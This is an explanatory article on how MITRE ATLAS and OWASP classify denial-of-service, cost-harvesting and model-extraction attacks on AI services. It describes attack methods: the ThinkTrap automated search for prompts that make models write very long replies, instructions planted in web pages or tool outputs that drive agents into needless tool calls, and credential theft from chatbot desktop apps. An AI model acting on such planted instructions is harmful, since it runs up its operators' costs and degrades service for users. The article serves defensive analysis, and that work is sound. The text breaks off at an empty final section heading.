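# How MITRE ATLAS and OWASP classify denial of service against AI systems

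## What do the two catalogues list, and why is an AI service easy to overload?

MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications are public catalogues of security problems in AI systems. Security teams use them as a shared vocabulary when they plan tests, report faults or compare products. Both cover denial of service, which means keeping a system so busy that its real users cannot get through. Both also cover a newer variant, in which the system keeps running but its owner receives a very large bill. MITRE and OWASP classify these attacks differently, and each has revised its entries several times.

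### Attacks and weaknesses

MITRE is a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. In computer security it is best known for ATT&CK, a knowledge base of what intruders do inside networks, which it began in 2013. ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) applies the same method to AI. It draws on real-world attacks and on demonstrations by red teams, who attack a system with its owner's permission to find its faults (MITRE, 2023). The catalogue dates from October 2020, and MITRE now updates it every month (Cunningham and Dotter, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, 2026).

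ATLAS takes its basic terms from ATT&CK. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a tactic as the "why" of an attacker's action, meaning the goal, and a technique as "how" the attacker reaches it. A sub-technique describes the same behaviour more narrowly. The July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has sixteen tactics. The most relevant here is Impact, which covers attempts to disrupt, corrupt or destroy an AI system, and Denial of AI Service is one technique for achieving it. Every item has an identifier. Impact is AML.TA0011, Denial of AI Service is AML.T0029, and sub-techniques add a further suffix, as in AML.T0034.001. Identifiers stay the same when names change, so old reports that cite AML.T0029 under its former name, Denial of ML Service, still refer to the correct technique.

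The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation that says it works through open-source projects and makes all its resources free to use. Most web developers are familiar with its "Top 10" lists of common security risks. The OWASP LLM Top 10 lists such risks for applications built on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. It has had three editions (2023, 2025 and 2026). OWASP (2026) dates the latest to August 3.

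Unlike an ATLAS identifier, an OWASP identifier records an entry's rank in a particular edition, so "LLM06" in a fault report is ambiguous without the year. LLM06:2025 is Excessive Agency, the risk that a model has more tools and permissions than its job needs. In the 2026 list, which the security company Invicti reproduces in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), LLM06:2026 is Unbounded Consumption, which covers overload and runaway cost.

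The two catalogues differ more fundamentally in viewpoint than in numbering. MITRE ATLAS catalogues what attackers do, while OWASP catalogues what is wrong with the application. Most ATLAS technique descriptions open with the words "Adversaries may". OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* describes an application that "allows users to conduct excessive and uncontrolled inferences", and lists fifteen preventive measures. An inference is one run of a trained model on an input to produce an output. OWASP writes mainly for the developers, data scientists and security experts who design and build these applications. They can do little about an attacker's intentions, but they can decide how much work the application will do for an unknown user.

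Suppose an honest customer pastes a company's entire email archive into a support chatbot and asks for a summary of every message. No ATLAS technique fits, because nobody has attacked anything. The OWASP entry clearly applies, because the application allowed uncontrolled inference, whatever the customer's motives. Announcing the 2025 edition, OWASP (2024) similarly explained that the entry now covered resource management and unexpected costs as well as denial of service.

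The contrast is only partial, because OWASP's entries include attack scenarios and MITRE publishes mitigations alongside its techniques. MITRE also maintains a separate list of software weaknesses, the Common Weakness Enumeration. One entry describes a product that lets an adversary consume excessive resources "without requiring the adversary to invest equivalent work". This gap between the sender's work and the recipient's is usually called cost asymmetry, and it is unusually large for language models.

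### Why inference is a bottleneck

A conventional web server answers many requests by looking something up, which it can do very quickly on cheap hardware. A language model computes its answers on graphics processors (GPUs) or similar specialised chips, which are expensive and often scarce. MITRE says this is why AI systems become "expensive bottlenecks". An operator short of ordinary servers can rent more within minutes, but getting more GPUs may be impossible or very expensive.

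Providers measure the length of a request in tokens, each a short word or a fragment of a longer one, and generally charge more for each token the model writes than for each one it reads. The model can process input tokens in parallel, but it produces output one token at a time, and each new token requires another complete run of the model. Computation therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, as *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains, and often faster, because the model must keep track of more and more preceding text. A long answer occupies part of the GPU's memory and computing time until the model finishes writing it.

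The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once, so it limits the combined length of the input and the output so far. It offers little protection, because developers want large windows for legitimate work such as reading contracts or code, and a request can be ruinously expensive while staying well within the limit.

An attacker still has to get the model to write at length. Li and colleagues automated the search for prompts that do this, without access to the target's internals. Their program starts from a short list of numbers, uses an openly available model to turn them into a prompt, sends the prompt to the target and measures the length of the reply. It then adjusts the numbers and tries again. Across eight LLM services, the search typically used 10,000 to 100,000 tokens and cost about $0.10 to $0.50. The team then sent the resulting prompts to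 a simulated service on a multi-GPU server. Five to ten prompts a minute cut the server's output to about 1% of its capacity, and the wait for the first token of a reply grew by up to 100 times.

The experiment is better evidence about a company that hosts its own model on a few machines than about the biggest commercial services, which spread traffic over far more hardware. The server's collapse probably also depended partly on how this service allocated its work. The evaluation capped replies at 4,096 tokens, and if the server test used the same cap, ten replies a minute amount to fewer than 700 tokens a second, which a well-tuned multi-GPU server can often exceed. Even so, the experiment shows that a damaging flow of requests can be slow enough to look like one busy user.

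Reasoning models widen the gap further. They write out intermediate working before answering, and the provider bills for it even when the user never sees it. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of inference prices, finds that reasoning models use substantially more tokens per task than other models. The number of hidden tokens also varies, so the advertised rate is a poor guide to the final cost. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites 336 comparisons of models on particular tasks. In roughly a third of them, the model with the lower listed price cost more to use.

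*Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) examines x402, a system through which software can pay for online services, and considers a merchant who resells a model's answers and charges by their visible length. If the model writes *h* hidden tokens and *v* visible ones, and each costs the merchant the same, the hidden tokens multiply the cost of the output by at least 1 + *h*/*v*. An answer with 200 visible tokens and 59,800 hidden ones costs 300 times as much to write as the same answer without the hidden tokens. Any pricing rule based only on the visible text gives both answers the same price, however accurately it counts tokens.

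### Outage, cost and copying

Excessive inference can lead to three harms, and much of the disagreement between the catalogues concerns whether they belong together.

A denial-of-service attack can cause an outage, in which the service slows down or stops. In a denial-of-wallet attack, the service stays up, but its owner pays for a large amount of work that nobody needed. The same traffic can cause either, depending on how the victim buys computing power. If a company owns eight GPUs, requests will queue while its costs barely change. A company that rents capacity by use, with software that adds machines automatically as demand rises, may notice nothing until the invoice arrives. Several companies can also bear the costs, since an application's owner may buy access through a cloud company that has a contract with the model's developer. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026) treats the developer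 and the cloud company as bearing the cost of hidden reasoning separately, with each deciding whether the arrangement is worth joining.

The remaining harm is the loss of the model through extraction, in which an attacker sends the model many queries and uses the answers to train a copy. The service can run smoothly throughout, and the attacker may even pay full price for every query and so look like a good customer in the victim's accounts.

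MITRE lists outages, inflated bills and model copying separately. Outages fall under Denial of AI Service (AML.T0029) and inflated bills under Cost Harvesting (AML.T0034). Copying appears as Extract AI Model (AML.T0024.002), under a technique for getting private information out through a model's ordinary interface. OWASP puts all three into Unbounded Consumption, arguing in its 2025 edition that the attacks depend on a common class of vulnerability. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, an Infosecurity Magazine article, reports that the 2026 definition again groups disruption, unsustainable cost and model cloning. This grouping makes sense for builders, because one missing control can expose an application to all three, but someone investigating an incident needs to know which one the attacker was after.

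### What a request limit does not limit

The usual defence against a flood of traffic is a rate limit, which caps how many requests one user may send in a given time. A rate limit can do little about cost, as a worked example shows. The example uses illustrative but plausible prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. For comparison, *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives list prices per million output tokens, as of September 24, 2026, of $0.50 for Grok-4.1-Fast, $30 for GPT-5.5 and $60 for OpenAI's older o1.

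A user sends a question of 500 tokens and receives an answer of 200. The input costs $0.0025 and the output $0.005, so the application's owner pays $0.0075. Another user sends a question of the same length, worded so that the model produces 60,000 tokens, most of which may be hidden reasoning. The input cost is the same, but the output now costs $1.50. The table compares the two cases for a user who sends exactly 60 requests a minute, the most the limit allows.

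| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 500 | 500 |
| Output tokens | 200 | 60,000 |
| Cost of one request | $0.0075 | about $1.50 |
| Cost of one hour (3,600 requests) | $27 | about $5,400 |
| Requests in progress at once, at 100 tokens a second each | 2 | 600 |

A limit on the number of requests does not limit cost, because cost depends on the number of tokens. Two users can both stay within the limit while one costs the owner some 200 times as much as the other.

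The last row of the table concerns capacity. At an assumed speed of 100 tokens a second, the model finishes a short answer in two seconds and a long one in ten minutes. If one new request for a long answer arrives every second, the model will eventually be writing 600 of them at once. A provider with enough hardware would serve them all, and the harm would be the bill. On a small server, they would crowd out everyone else's requests and cause an outage.

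Long inputs also cost money. If the application lets users submit 200,000 tokens at a time, a request of that length costs $1 at the same prices, not counting the output.

Invicti reports that the entry in the 2026 OWASP LLM Top 10 now treats limits on request counts alone as insufficient and calls for token-based controls and spending caps. In the example, capping each answer at 2,000 output tokens, including hidden reasoning, would reduce the most expensive request to about five cents and the worst hour (leaving aside very long inputs) to $189. The cap would also cut short long answers that customers had good reason to want, a trade-off that Li and colleagues found in the defences they tested.

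Agents, systems that let a model call tools and take several steps on its own, complicate even this remedy. The security firm Citadelo points out in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that an agent can turn a single request into many further operations. If each of those 60 requests a minute triggered 40 model calls, and every call reached the 2,000-token ceiling, an hour of this traffic would cost $7,560.

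## How does MITRE ATLAS separate overloading a service from running up its bill?

MITRE created Denial of AI Service (AML.T0029) and Cost Harvesting (AML.T0034) on May 13, 2021, and placed both under the Impact tactic. MITRE has since changed "ML" to "AI" in the name of Denial of AI Service, but the entry is still simple, with a three-sentence description and no sub-techniques. MITRE made Cost Harvesting much more detailed on March 30, 2026, by adding three sub-techniques.

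### What each entry covers

An attacker can carry out Denial of AI Service by flooding a system with requests or by sending inputs that demand what MITRE's *Denial of AI Service* calls "heavy amounts of useless compute". The entry applies to generative models, agents and predictive AI (systems such as fraud detectors that return a label or a score). Flooding a factory's image classifier with requests and sending a chatbot a single question that takes heavy compute to answer are therefore the same technique.

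In Cost Harvesting, the attacker pushes a victim's AI service beyond its normal load to make it more expensive to run. One sub-technique, Excessive Queries (AML.T0034.000), means sending a very large number of ordinary requests that each take little work. Another, Resource-Intensive Queries (AML.T0034.001), means sending fewer requests that each take a lot of work, because they are very long, call for a very long answer or require complex reasoning. MITRE notes that these requests may be harder to detect and block than a flood of ordinary ones.

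Agentic Resource Consumption (AML.T0034.002) applies only to agents. The attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or the data a tool returns, and the agent then makes needless tool calls or keeps delegating tasks to itself. The expensive requests come from the victim's own software, often while it is working for a real customer, so blocking the account behind the traffic would cut off that customer without stopping the attacker.

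MITRE's *Cost Harvesting* also distinguishes the technique from resource hijacking, in which an attacker uses someone else's computing power, memory or storage for their own purposes. A criminal who mines cryptocurrency on a victim's GPUs is hijacking them, and the victim's bill is a side effect. Running pointless jobs on the same GPUs to hurt the owner would be cost harvesting, even if the bill were the same.

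MITRE's case study of attacks on Ray, a system for running AI workloads across many machines, fits this distinction. Researchers found cryptocurrency miners on exposed Ray clusters, and MITRE recorded the loss under a separate technique, Financial Harm (AML.T0048.000). By the same reasoning, most stolen-key cases fall outside Cost Harvesting, since the thieves usually want to use the model or sell access to it.

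### Demonstrated and Feasible

In September 2025 MITRE began to label each technique with a maturity level, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines as the level of evidence behind the technique's use. A Feasible technique has worked in a research or academic setting. A Demonstrated one has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration "on a realistic AI-enabled system". Realized means that a real attacker has used the technique in an incident. A very damaging attack can therefore have a low label if nobody has yet documented one outside a laboratory.

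In the July 2026 data, Denial of AI Service has the maturity label Demonstrated, while Cost Harvesting and its three sub-techniques are labeled only Feasible. Extract AI Model, by comparison, is labeled Realized. These differences may affect how others prioritize the techniques. PromptRiskDB, a third-party database that republishes ATLAS entries, gives Denial of AI Service a priority score of 49 and Cost Harvesting a score of 16. It displays the maturity label directly beneath the score, though the label may not be the only reason for the gap.

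The evidence for the higher label is less straightforward than it looks. One case study that MITRE lists under Denial of AI Service (AML.T0029) is AIKatz, an exercise by the security company Lumia. Lumia showed that an attacker who already had access to someone's computer could copy login credentials from the memory of the Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot desktop applications and act as that user. MITRE files two possible consequences under this technique. The attacker could delete the victim's chats as fast as the victim opened them, or send so many messages that the provider banned the account.

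Both scenarios would deny the victim a service without overloading anything. The model would keep answering other users, and in the second scenario the provider's own defence against abuse would cause the harm. MITRE says only that the attacker "could" take these steps, so the case is better evidence of impersonation than of denial of service. Anthropic and OpenAI both closed Lumia's reports as informational, in Anthropic's case because the attack was local.

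MathGPT, the other case that PromptRiskDB lists, is stronger. This public web application used GPT-3 to turn mathematics questions into Python code, which it then ran. In a 2023 exercise, a user got it to write and run a program that never finished, and the application stayed frozen until its server restarted. That was a real outage of a live application, which is enough for Demonstrated under MITRE's definition. However, the Python interpreter did the endless work, while the model only had to write a short program, so the case is weak evidence on whether floods or long answers can exhaust a model's hardware.

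In both exercises the attacker could also have cost the victim money. The MathGPT user obtained the application's GPT-3 key and could have used up the application's budget, while the AIKatz attacker could have sent spam from the account of someone who paid by the token. MITRE files both possibilities under Financial Harm, though the AIKatz example, at least, looks very much like Cost Harvesting. If MITRE had filed it there, it would have illustrated that technique with something the attacker could have done, as the steps under Denial of AI Service do for theirs.

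### How strong is the evidence on costly inputs?

For Resource-Intensive Queries, MITRE cites *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov et al., 2020), which searched for inputs that maximise a neural network's energy use and response time. These inputs increased the energy consumption of vision and language models by a factor of 10 to 200. *Sponge Examples* showed that the energy and time needed for an inference can depend heavily on the input, even when the model and hardware stay the same. It did not measure financial cost, and its models were much smaller than current ones.

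ThinkTrap, the automated search for prompts that produce very long replies, is more relevant to current services. Li and colleagues compared it with two "semantic" prompts and two heuristic attacks based on the sponge idea. ThinkTrap reliably produced long replies on all eight hosted services, while the older methods often failed to. In one test on the team's own server, GPU memory use doubled over a series of ThinkTrap prompts. The GPUs eventually reached their memory limits and some processes crashed.

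This is good evidence for overload, at least on a small deployment. The evidence for financial harm is more indirect, since the researchers measured tokens and delays, not costs. At the earlier example's price of $25 per million output tokens, a reply at the evaluation's 4,096-token cap costs about ten cents. Ten such replies a minute, the upper end of the rate that crippled the test server, would cost about $61 an hour. That would be a nuisance for a company that buys access to a large commercial model, but it is far less than the earlier example's $5,400 an hour. An attacker would need many accounts, or a service with a much higher cap, to do serious financial damage this way.

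The label Feasible seems cautious for Resource-Intensive Queries. The long replies came from eight hosted services, which a reasonable reader could call a demonstration on realistic systems. The label is easier to defend for Cost Harvesting as a whole, because the definition requires an attempt to cause financial harm and the researchers were paying for their own queries.

The Realized maturity label will be harder to reach. MITRE would need an incident in which a real attacker drove up a victim's costs, and some reason to believe that this was the attacker's goal. Companies seldom have a motive to publish such bills, which are embarrassing, and a bill would not show the attacker's intent anyway. Cost Harvesting could therefore keep a low maturity label for years even if such attacks were fairly common.

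### What the mitigations miss

The July 2026 data attaches five mitigations to one or both techniques.

| Mitigation | Denial of AI Service | Cost Harvesting | Sub-techniques of Cost Harvesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit AI Service Query Volume and Rate (AML.M0004) | Yes | Yes | None |
| Predictive AI Adversarial Input Detection (AML.M0015) | Yes | No | None |
| Control Access to AI Models and Data in Production (AML.M0019) | Yes | Yes | None |
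| AI Red Team (AML.M0035) | Yes | Yes | All three |
| Limit AI Workload Resource Consumption (AML.M0036) | Yes | Yes | Resource-Intensive Queries, Agentic Resource Consumption |

MITRE recommends setting query limits for each user, key or device, and combining short-term limits with longer-term quotas. It acknowledges that attackers may spread requests over many accounts and that limits may not stop attacks that need few requests, such as ThinkTrap. The table lists query limits as a mitigation for Cost Harvesting but not for Excessive Queries, even though they suit that sub-technique best, so anyone who looks up mitigations for Excessive Queries alone will find only red teaming.

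Access control requires users to identify themselves before they can reach the model. It deters anonymous abuse and makes it easier to cut off an offender, but anyone who can open an account will pass the check. The AIKatz attacker would also pass, because that attacker uses the victim's credentials.

MITRE's input detection mitigation has become a poor fit for language models. PromptRiskDB preserves its older, more general name, Adversarial Input Detection. MITRE revised the mitigation on July 31, 2026, and it now covers only predictive AI, although the Denial of AI Service technique still covers generative models and agents. The advice for that technique is to assess queries before running the model, or to set a timeout for those that use too many resources. Queries to a chatbot are difficult to assess in advance because a short, innocent-looking question can lead to a very long answer.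 A timeout works on any kind of model, but by the time it takes effect the operator has already paid for the computation, and the sender can try again.

Li and colleagues tested two further defences against ThinkTrap. One stopped the model when its output became repetitive. It helped only a little, because the replies often avoided obvious repetition, and the checking added work for every token. The other let each request produce about 1,024 tokens before the server switched to another user's request. This kept one prompt from monopolising the GPUs, but it slowed service for customers who needed long answers. It would do little to reduce the bill, since the model could still write every token over several turns.

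MITRE's newest mitigation, AML.M0036, deals with cost more directly. Added on July 31, 2026, it calls for limits on running time, memory, computation and the size of inputs and outputs. For agents, it adds limits on repeated steps, tool calls, delegation and spending on outside services. MITRE advises applying these limits across an agent's whole workflow and presents them as a complement to query limits. Both are necessary because a per-request limit won't stop a flood of requests that each stay just under it.

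A spending cap limits the financial loss, but it can also let an attacker cause an outage. Suppose a company sets a cap of $500 a day, and an attacker starts sending the $61-an-hour traffic at midnight. Even with no real customers, the application will reach its cap shortly after eight in the morning and stop working for the rest of the day. AIKatz involves a similar problem, with a limit on messages instead of spending. Separate caps for each account reduce the danger if the attacker cannot open accounts freely.

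Red teaming, which MITRE added to the list on July 21, 2026, lets a company discover such effects before an attacker does. For Denial of AI Service, the recommended exercises include failures in the services an AI system depends on. For Cost Harvesting, testers check that budgets, alerts and automatic stops work. The tests themselves do not block anything. D3FEND, MITRE's separate catalogue of defensive methods, reproduces both definitions but is not yet much help to defenders, because MITRE has not linked either technique to the files, processes or other digital objects through which D3FEND connects attacks to defences.

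### Intent as the dividing line

The two techniques differ mainly in whether the attacker wants an outage or a large bill. Their methods and effects overlap almost completely. Both cover floods of requests and small numbers of inputs that take a lot of computation. MITRE lists slow responses, throttled requests and "outright service unavailability" among the possible results of Cost Harvesting. Its description of Excessive Queries also includes overwhelming the system's capacity as part of the attacker's goal, alongside raising its costs.

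That difference is worth recording. If the victim's cloud service adds machines and absorbs the load, an attacker who wants an outage has failed and will probably send more traffic, while one who wants to run up the bill has succeeded. The defender should therefore watch queues and response times for the first kind of attack, and spending by each account for the second. Intent also matters when working out who is responsible, since a rival and an extortionist may choose different kinds of harm.

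The distinction still fits poorly in ATLAS, where tactics record the "why" of an attack and techniques the "how". Denial of AI Service and Cost Harvesting are techniques, but they share a tactic and most of their methods, so they differ mainly in the attacker's specific goal, which is a "why". An analyst recording an outage caused by a few resource-intensive prompts can choose Denial of AI Service (AML.T0029), which has no sub-technique for such prompts, or the Cost Harvesting sub-technique AML.T0034.001, which describes the method exactly but implies a financial motive.

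Defenders rarely have direct evidence of motive, such as an extortion demand. They can see which accounts sent requests, how long the replies were, how the service performed and what it all cost. But a malicious rival could produce much the same records as a customer whose faulty program keeps resending a failed request, or as someone copying the model. Analysts usually have to infer the motive from the pattern of traffic, which makes detailed logs valuable. MITRE attaches its AI Telemetry Logging mitigation (AML.M0024) to model extraction, but not to Denial of AI Service or Cost Harvesting.

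An analyst can record several ATLAS techniques for one incident, as MITRE did with AIKatz. When an analyst has good reason to suspect an attack but the motive is unclear, listing both AML.T0029 and AML.T0034, along with the measured delay and cost, is more honest than guessing which harm the attacker intended.

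## How did OWASP's Model Denial of Service become Unbounded Consumption?

In 2023, OWASP's entry described slow or unavailable service. It has since expanded to cover large bills, copied models and runaway agents, but the recommended controls have not always addressed these additions.

### Model Denial of Service in 2023

OWASP's *LLM04*, the 2023 entry, describes an attacker who uses so much of a model's resources that service gets worse for everyone, including the attacker. It mentions high costs only as a possible further consequence. It also names interference with the context window as an emerging concern, and four of its six examples involve it. An attacker might send a stream of inputs that are too long for the window, repeat such inputs, make the model repeatedly expand and reprocess its context, or flood it with inputs of varying lengths that each just fit the window.

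This emphasis is outdated. An application can count the tokens in an input before the model runs and reject an overlong one with little computation. Inputs that just fit the context window are a bigger problem because the model has to process them in full. OWASP recommended input limits based on the size of the window, which would let these through. ThinkTrap's prompts would probably pass too, since they consume resources through the replies they produce. None of the seven controls in the 2023 entry mentions output length. The closest is a cap on resource use per request, which OWASP presents as a way to make complex requests run more slowly. Slowing these requests protects other users but does not necessarily reduce the bill.

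One scenario in the 2023 entry already described an attack on an agent. A tool built on a language model reads a web page while answering a harmless question, and text on the page makes the tool send many more web requests. MITRE didn't add its technique for much the same attack, Agentic Resource Consumption, until 2026. The 2023 entry also recommended limiting the number of actions a system could queue and the total number it could take. The 2025 edition kept that recommendation but dropped the scenario.

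The only real incident in the 2023 entry happened at Sourcegraph, a company that makes tools for searching and writing code. An attacker used an administrator's leaked access token (a credential) to change the rate limits on the company's API, the interface other programs use to access its service. OWASP says this allowed abnormal volumes of requests, "potentially causing service disruptions". The reading list in the 2025 entry labels the incident a "DoS Attack" without qualification.

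Sourcegraph is an odd example for an entry that is mostly about resource-heavy inputs, because the attacker did not need such an input. OWASP's recommended controls included rate limits, but the incident shows that these are only as secure as the accounts that can change them. None of the 2023 controls dealt with stolen credentials.

### The merger with Model Theft

In the 2025 edition of its list, OWASP renamed Model Denial of Service to Unbounded Consumption, moved it from fourth place to tenth, and merged it with Model Theft, which had held tenth place in 2023. Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing for AI agents, dates the 2025 edition to November 18, 2024.

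The new entry's first sentence mistakenly defines Unbounded Consumption as the process in which a model "generates outputs based on input queries or prompts". That describes all inference, including every ordinary chatbot reply. The real definition comes in the next paragraph, which says the risk occurs when an application allows excessive and uncontrolled inference. The mistake matters more because OWASP also uses the first sentence as the entry's summary in its online list of the ten risks, so a developer who reads only the summary will not learn what the risk is.

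Four of the entry's seven examples concern resources. OWASP kept floods of variable-length inputs, streams of overlong inputs and unusually demanding queries, and added denial of wallet. The other three examples concern copying or probing the model:

- In model extraction, an attacker collects enough answers through the API to reproduce part of the model or build a substitute.
- In functional replication, the attacker uses the model's answers as training data for another model, which then behaves much like the original.
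- In a side-channel attack, the attacker exploits the application's input filtering to learn about the model's architecture and its weights, the numbers that it learned in training.

OWASP's reason for the merger, that all these attacks depend on the same class of vulnerability, is somewhat persuasive. Someone who wants to copy a model usually needs many of its answers, and an application without quotas will supply them very quickly.

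But copying can look like ordinary use. Suppose an attacker wants 50,000 answers, each costing $0.0075, like the short answer in the earlier pricing example. At that example's limit of 60 requests a minute, collecting them would take about 14 hours. Over 100 days, the attacker would need only 500 requests a day, or 50 from each of ten accounts. The answers would cost the application's owner $375 in total. A usage limit strict enough to stop this attacker would also stop many honest customers. In practice, the number of answers needed depends on what the attacker wants to copy.

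The recommended controls also suggest that resource exhaustion and model copying are different problems. OWASP advises developers to hide or obscure log probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each possible token and so give a copier more information than the text alone. It also recommends watermarking, which puts a detectable pattern into a model's output so that the owner can recognise unauthorised use later. Neither control would relieve an overloaded server, and timeouts and limits on input size do little against someone who copies a model by asking short, ordinary questions. Quotas and logs help with both problems, which gives the merger some basis, but a team could eliminate the risk of runaway costs and still have a model that is easy to copy.

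The merger also left out one kind of theft. Model Theft covered attackers who gain unauthorised access to a model and take it, which would include copying the file of weights from a server. Copying the file requires no inference, so it falls outside the 2025 definition. The 2025 entry still recommends access controls for the places where developers store and train models, and its reading list includes an article about the leak of Meta's LLaMA model. These look like remnants of the old Model Theft entry.

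OWASP added denial of wallet, but none of the fifteen controls in the 2025 entry is a budget or a cap on costs. One control recommends dynamic scaling, in which the system adds capacity as demand rises. This helps prevent outages, but in a denial-of-wallet attack the extra capacity increases the bill. A developer who followed the list closely could build a service that rarely goes down but whose costs are capped only by its request limits.

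### Cost asymmetry in 2026

OWASP dates the release of the 2026 edition to August 3, while Infosecurity Magazine gives August 4. Both dates come from OWASP's website, one from the release page and the other from the picture of the document's cover, according to *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a post on the Taiwanese technology site iThome.

Unbounded Consumption is now LLM06:2026, and OWASP has shifted its emphasis from the victim's overloaded system to cost asymmetry. In a passage that Invicti quotes, OWASP names three ways to exploit that asymmetry: carefully written prompts, stolen credentials and manipulated workflows. ThinkTrap, incidents like Sourcegraph's and the web page that sets off a chain of requests all fit that list.

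Invicti names three things that multiply the cost of a single input: reasoning models, requests that include images or other media, and chains of tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to outside data and software. The context window has also returned to OWASP's list of risks, now as "Large-Context Abuse," according to *淺談OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications-Unbounded Consumption* (jj900314, 2026). The article explains that a long conversation can force the model to reprocess a growing amount of text with every new question.

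Suppose each turn of a conversation adds 2,000 tokens, and the application sends the whole history to the model every time. After 50 turns the history is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has processed 2.55 million tokens across all turns. At the earlier example's price of $5 per million input tokens, that costs $12.75, compared with $0.50 for processing the full history once. Some providers discount repeated text, which would reduce the difference. No single input in this conversation is suspicious or needs to exceed the context window.

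Agents can multiply costs much faster. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request can lead to "dozens or hundreds of operations" as the agent reasons at length, calls models repeatedly, searches outside services, starts new cloud workloads and keeps retrying failed steps. He added that an agent caught in a loop can exhaust a budget just as an attacker can. OWASP's focus on weaknesses works well here, since the developer needs the same safeguards either way.

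Agents also make the entry's scope less clear. In December 2025 OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which covers models that act through tools and carry memory between sessions. The LLM list covers the model as a component of an application. An agent that keeps calling itself could fall under either list, and Invicti notes that the Unbounded Consumption entry refers readers to the agentic one.

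The table shows how the main controls on consumption have changed. The 2026 column combines the accounts of Invicti, Respan and Citadelo.

| Control | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on input size | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on the number of requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Timeouts and throttling | Slows complex requests | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on an application's actions | Queued and total actions | Queued and total actions | Circuit breakers for loops and recursion |
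| Cost controls based on tokens | No | No | Yes |
| Hard spending caps | No | No | Yes |

A circuit breaker automatically stops an agent. It might do so after a set number of steps, or when the agent has delegated a task to itself too many times. Together with the spending cap, it fills the most serious gap in the 2025 list. But as the example of the $500 daily cap showed, a cap shared by all users can let an attacker cheaply cause an outage. Separate budgets for each user and session, which Cohen recommends, are safer.

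### Stolen credentials and copied models

The mention of stolen credentials matters because these thefts have become expensive. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, has investigated cases of "LLMjacking", in which criminals use or resell access to a victim's AI models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts the cost to victims at hundreds of thousands of dollars. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in one day in some cases. The victims included financial, retail, technology and transport companies.

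Cost asymmetry describes these cases well, since the thief pays nothing for the computation. The older definition, an application that lets users run too many inferences, fits them less well. A thief with the key to a company's cloud account can often call the model directly, bypassing the company's application and its token limits. A spending cap on the cloud account would still work if the cloud company enforced it immediately rather than just sending a warning. At a steady $100,000 a day, a $500 cap would stop the charges after about seven minutes.

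OWASP's grouping is more useful here than MITRE's distinction by intent, because the victim needs a spending cap and a way to revoke the key whatever the thief intended. MITRE's distinction leaves most of these thefts outside Cost Harvesting (AML.T0034), even when the bill is ruinous.

The new emphasis on cost asymmetry is a poor explanation for the merger with Model Theft. The 2026 entry still covers model extraction, according to Eric, who worked from OWASP's PDF. But the attacker in the earlier example could pay full price for all 50,000 answers, and the victim would then lose no money on computation. The damage would come from the value of the copied model, and a spending cap high enough for ordinary customers would not prevent it.

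Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP still recommends sandboxing, which restricts the model's access to networks, internal services and APIs. Sandboxing can make it harder for an attacker to send stolen data to an outside server, but it would not stop someone from saving the answers the application gives to every customer.

### What the rise to sixth place can show

OWASP based its earlier rankings on the judgement of practitioners. For 2026 it also used 7,714 incidents that the project collected from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Steve Wilson, the project's co-chair, told ReversingLabs that automated classifiers found enough detail to sort 6,639 of them, or about 86%.

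The practitioners' vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. The project's leaders wanted to stop a single noisy year of data from overturning the judgement of hundreds of practitioners, but to let the data move an entry when the two disagreed sharply. Misinformation did poorly in the vote but ranked near the top on incidents, and rose from ninth to seventh. Prompt injection, in which an attacker's text changes a model's behaviour, stayed first because of the vote, though it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone.

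For Unbounded Consumption, the accounts from Invicti, ReversingLabs, Respan and Citadelo give only the combined result, sixth place. Very different vote and incident ranks could produce that result. Suppose OWASP took a weighted average of the two ranks. A risk that came fifth in the vote and ninth on incidents would score 6 (0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 9), and so would a risk that came seventh in the vote and third on incidents. Sixth place alone therefore doesn't show whether practitioners are more or less worried about the risk than the incident record suggests.

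The explanations for the rise are inconclusive. Invicti attributes it to the new focus on cost asymmetry. Infosecurity Magazine says OWASP attributed it to the resources and costs required to deal with the problem.

The size of Unbounded Consumption's move has caused some confusion. Invicti calls Excessive Agency's rise from sixth to third the biggest on the list, although Unbounded Consumption climbed four places. ReversingLabs ranks Misinformation sixth and Unbounded Consumption seventh, while Eric's list and the one in SC Media both put Unbounded Consumption sixth.

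The rise shows that OWASP now ranks the entry above four risks that outranked it in 2025, including Improper Output Handling, which fell from fifth to tenth. It is much weaker evidence that attacks have become more common, because OWASP changed both the ranking method and the scope of the entry between editions, and an entry in tenth place can only rise, stay there or leave the list. Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, describes the fall of Improper Output Handling as "a relative move on a crowded list", a caution that also applies to this entry's rise.

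Denial of wallet may look rarer in the incident data than it is, because vulnerability databases mostly record software faults, not unexpected bills. They also record ordinary bugs that crash model-serving software. If OWASP's classifiers counted those bugs as Unbounded Consumption, the bugs could have raised the entry's incident rank without providing any evidence about runaway bills.

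## How do security teams use these entries, and where do they mislead?

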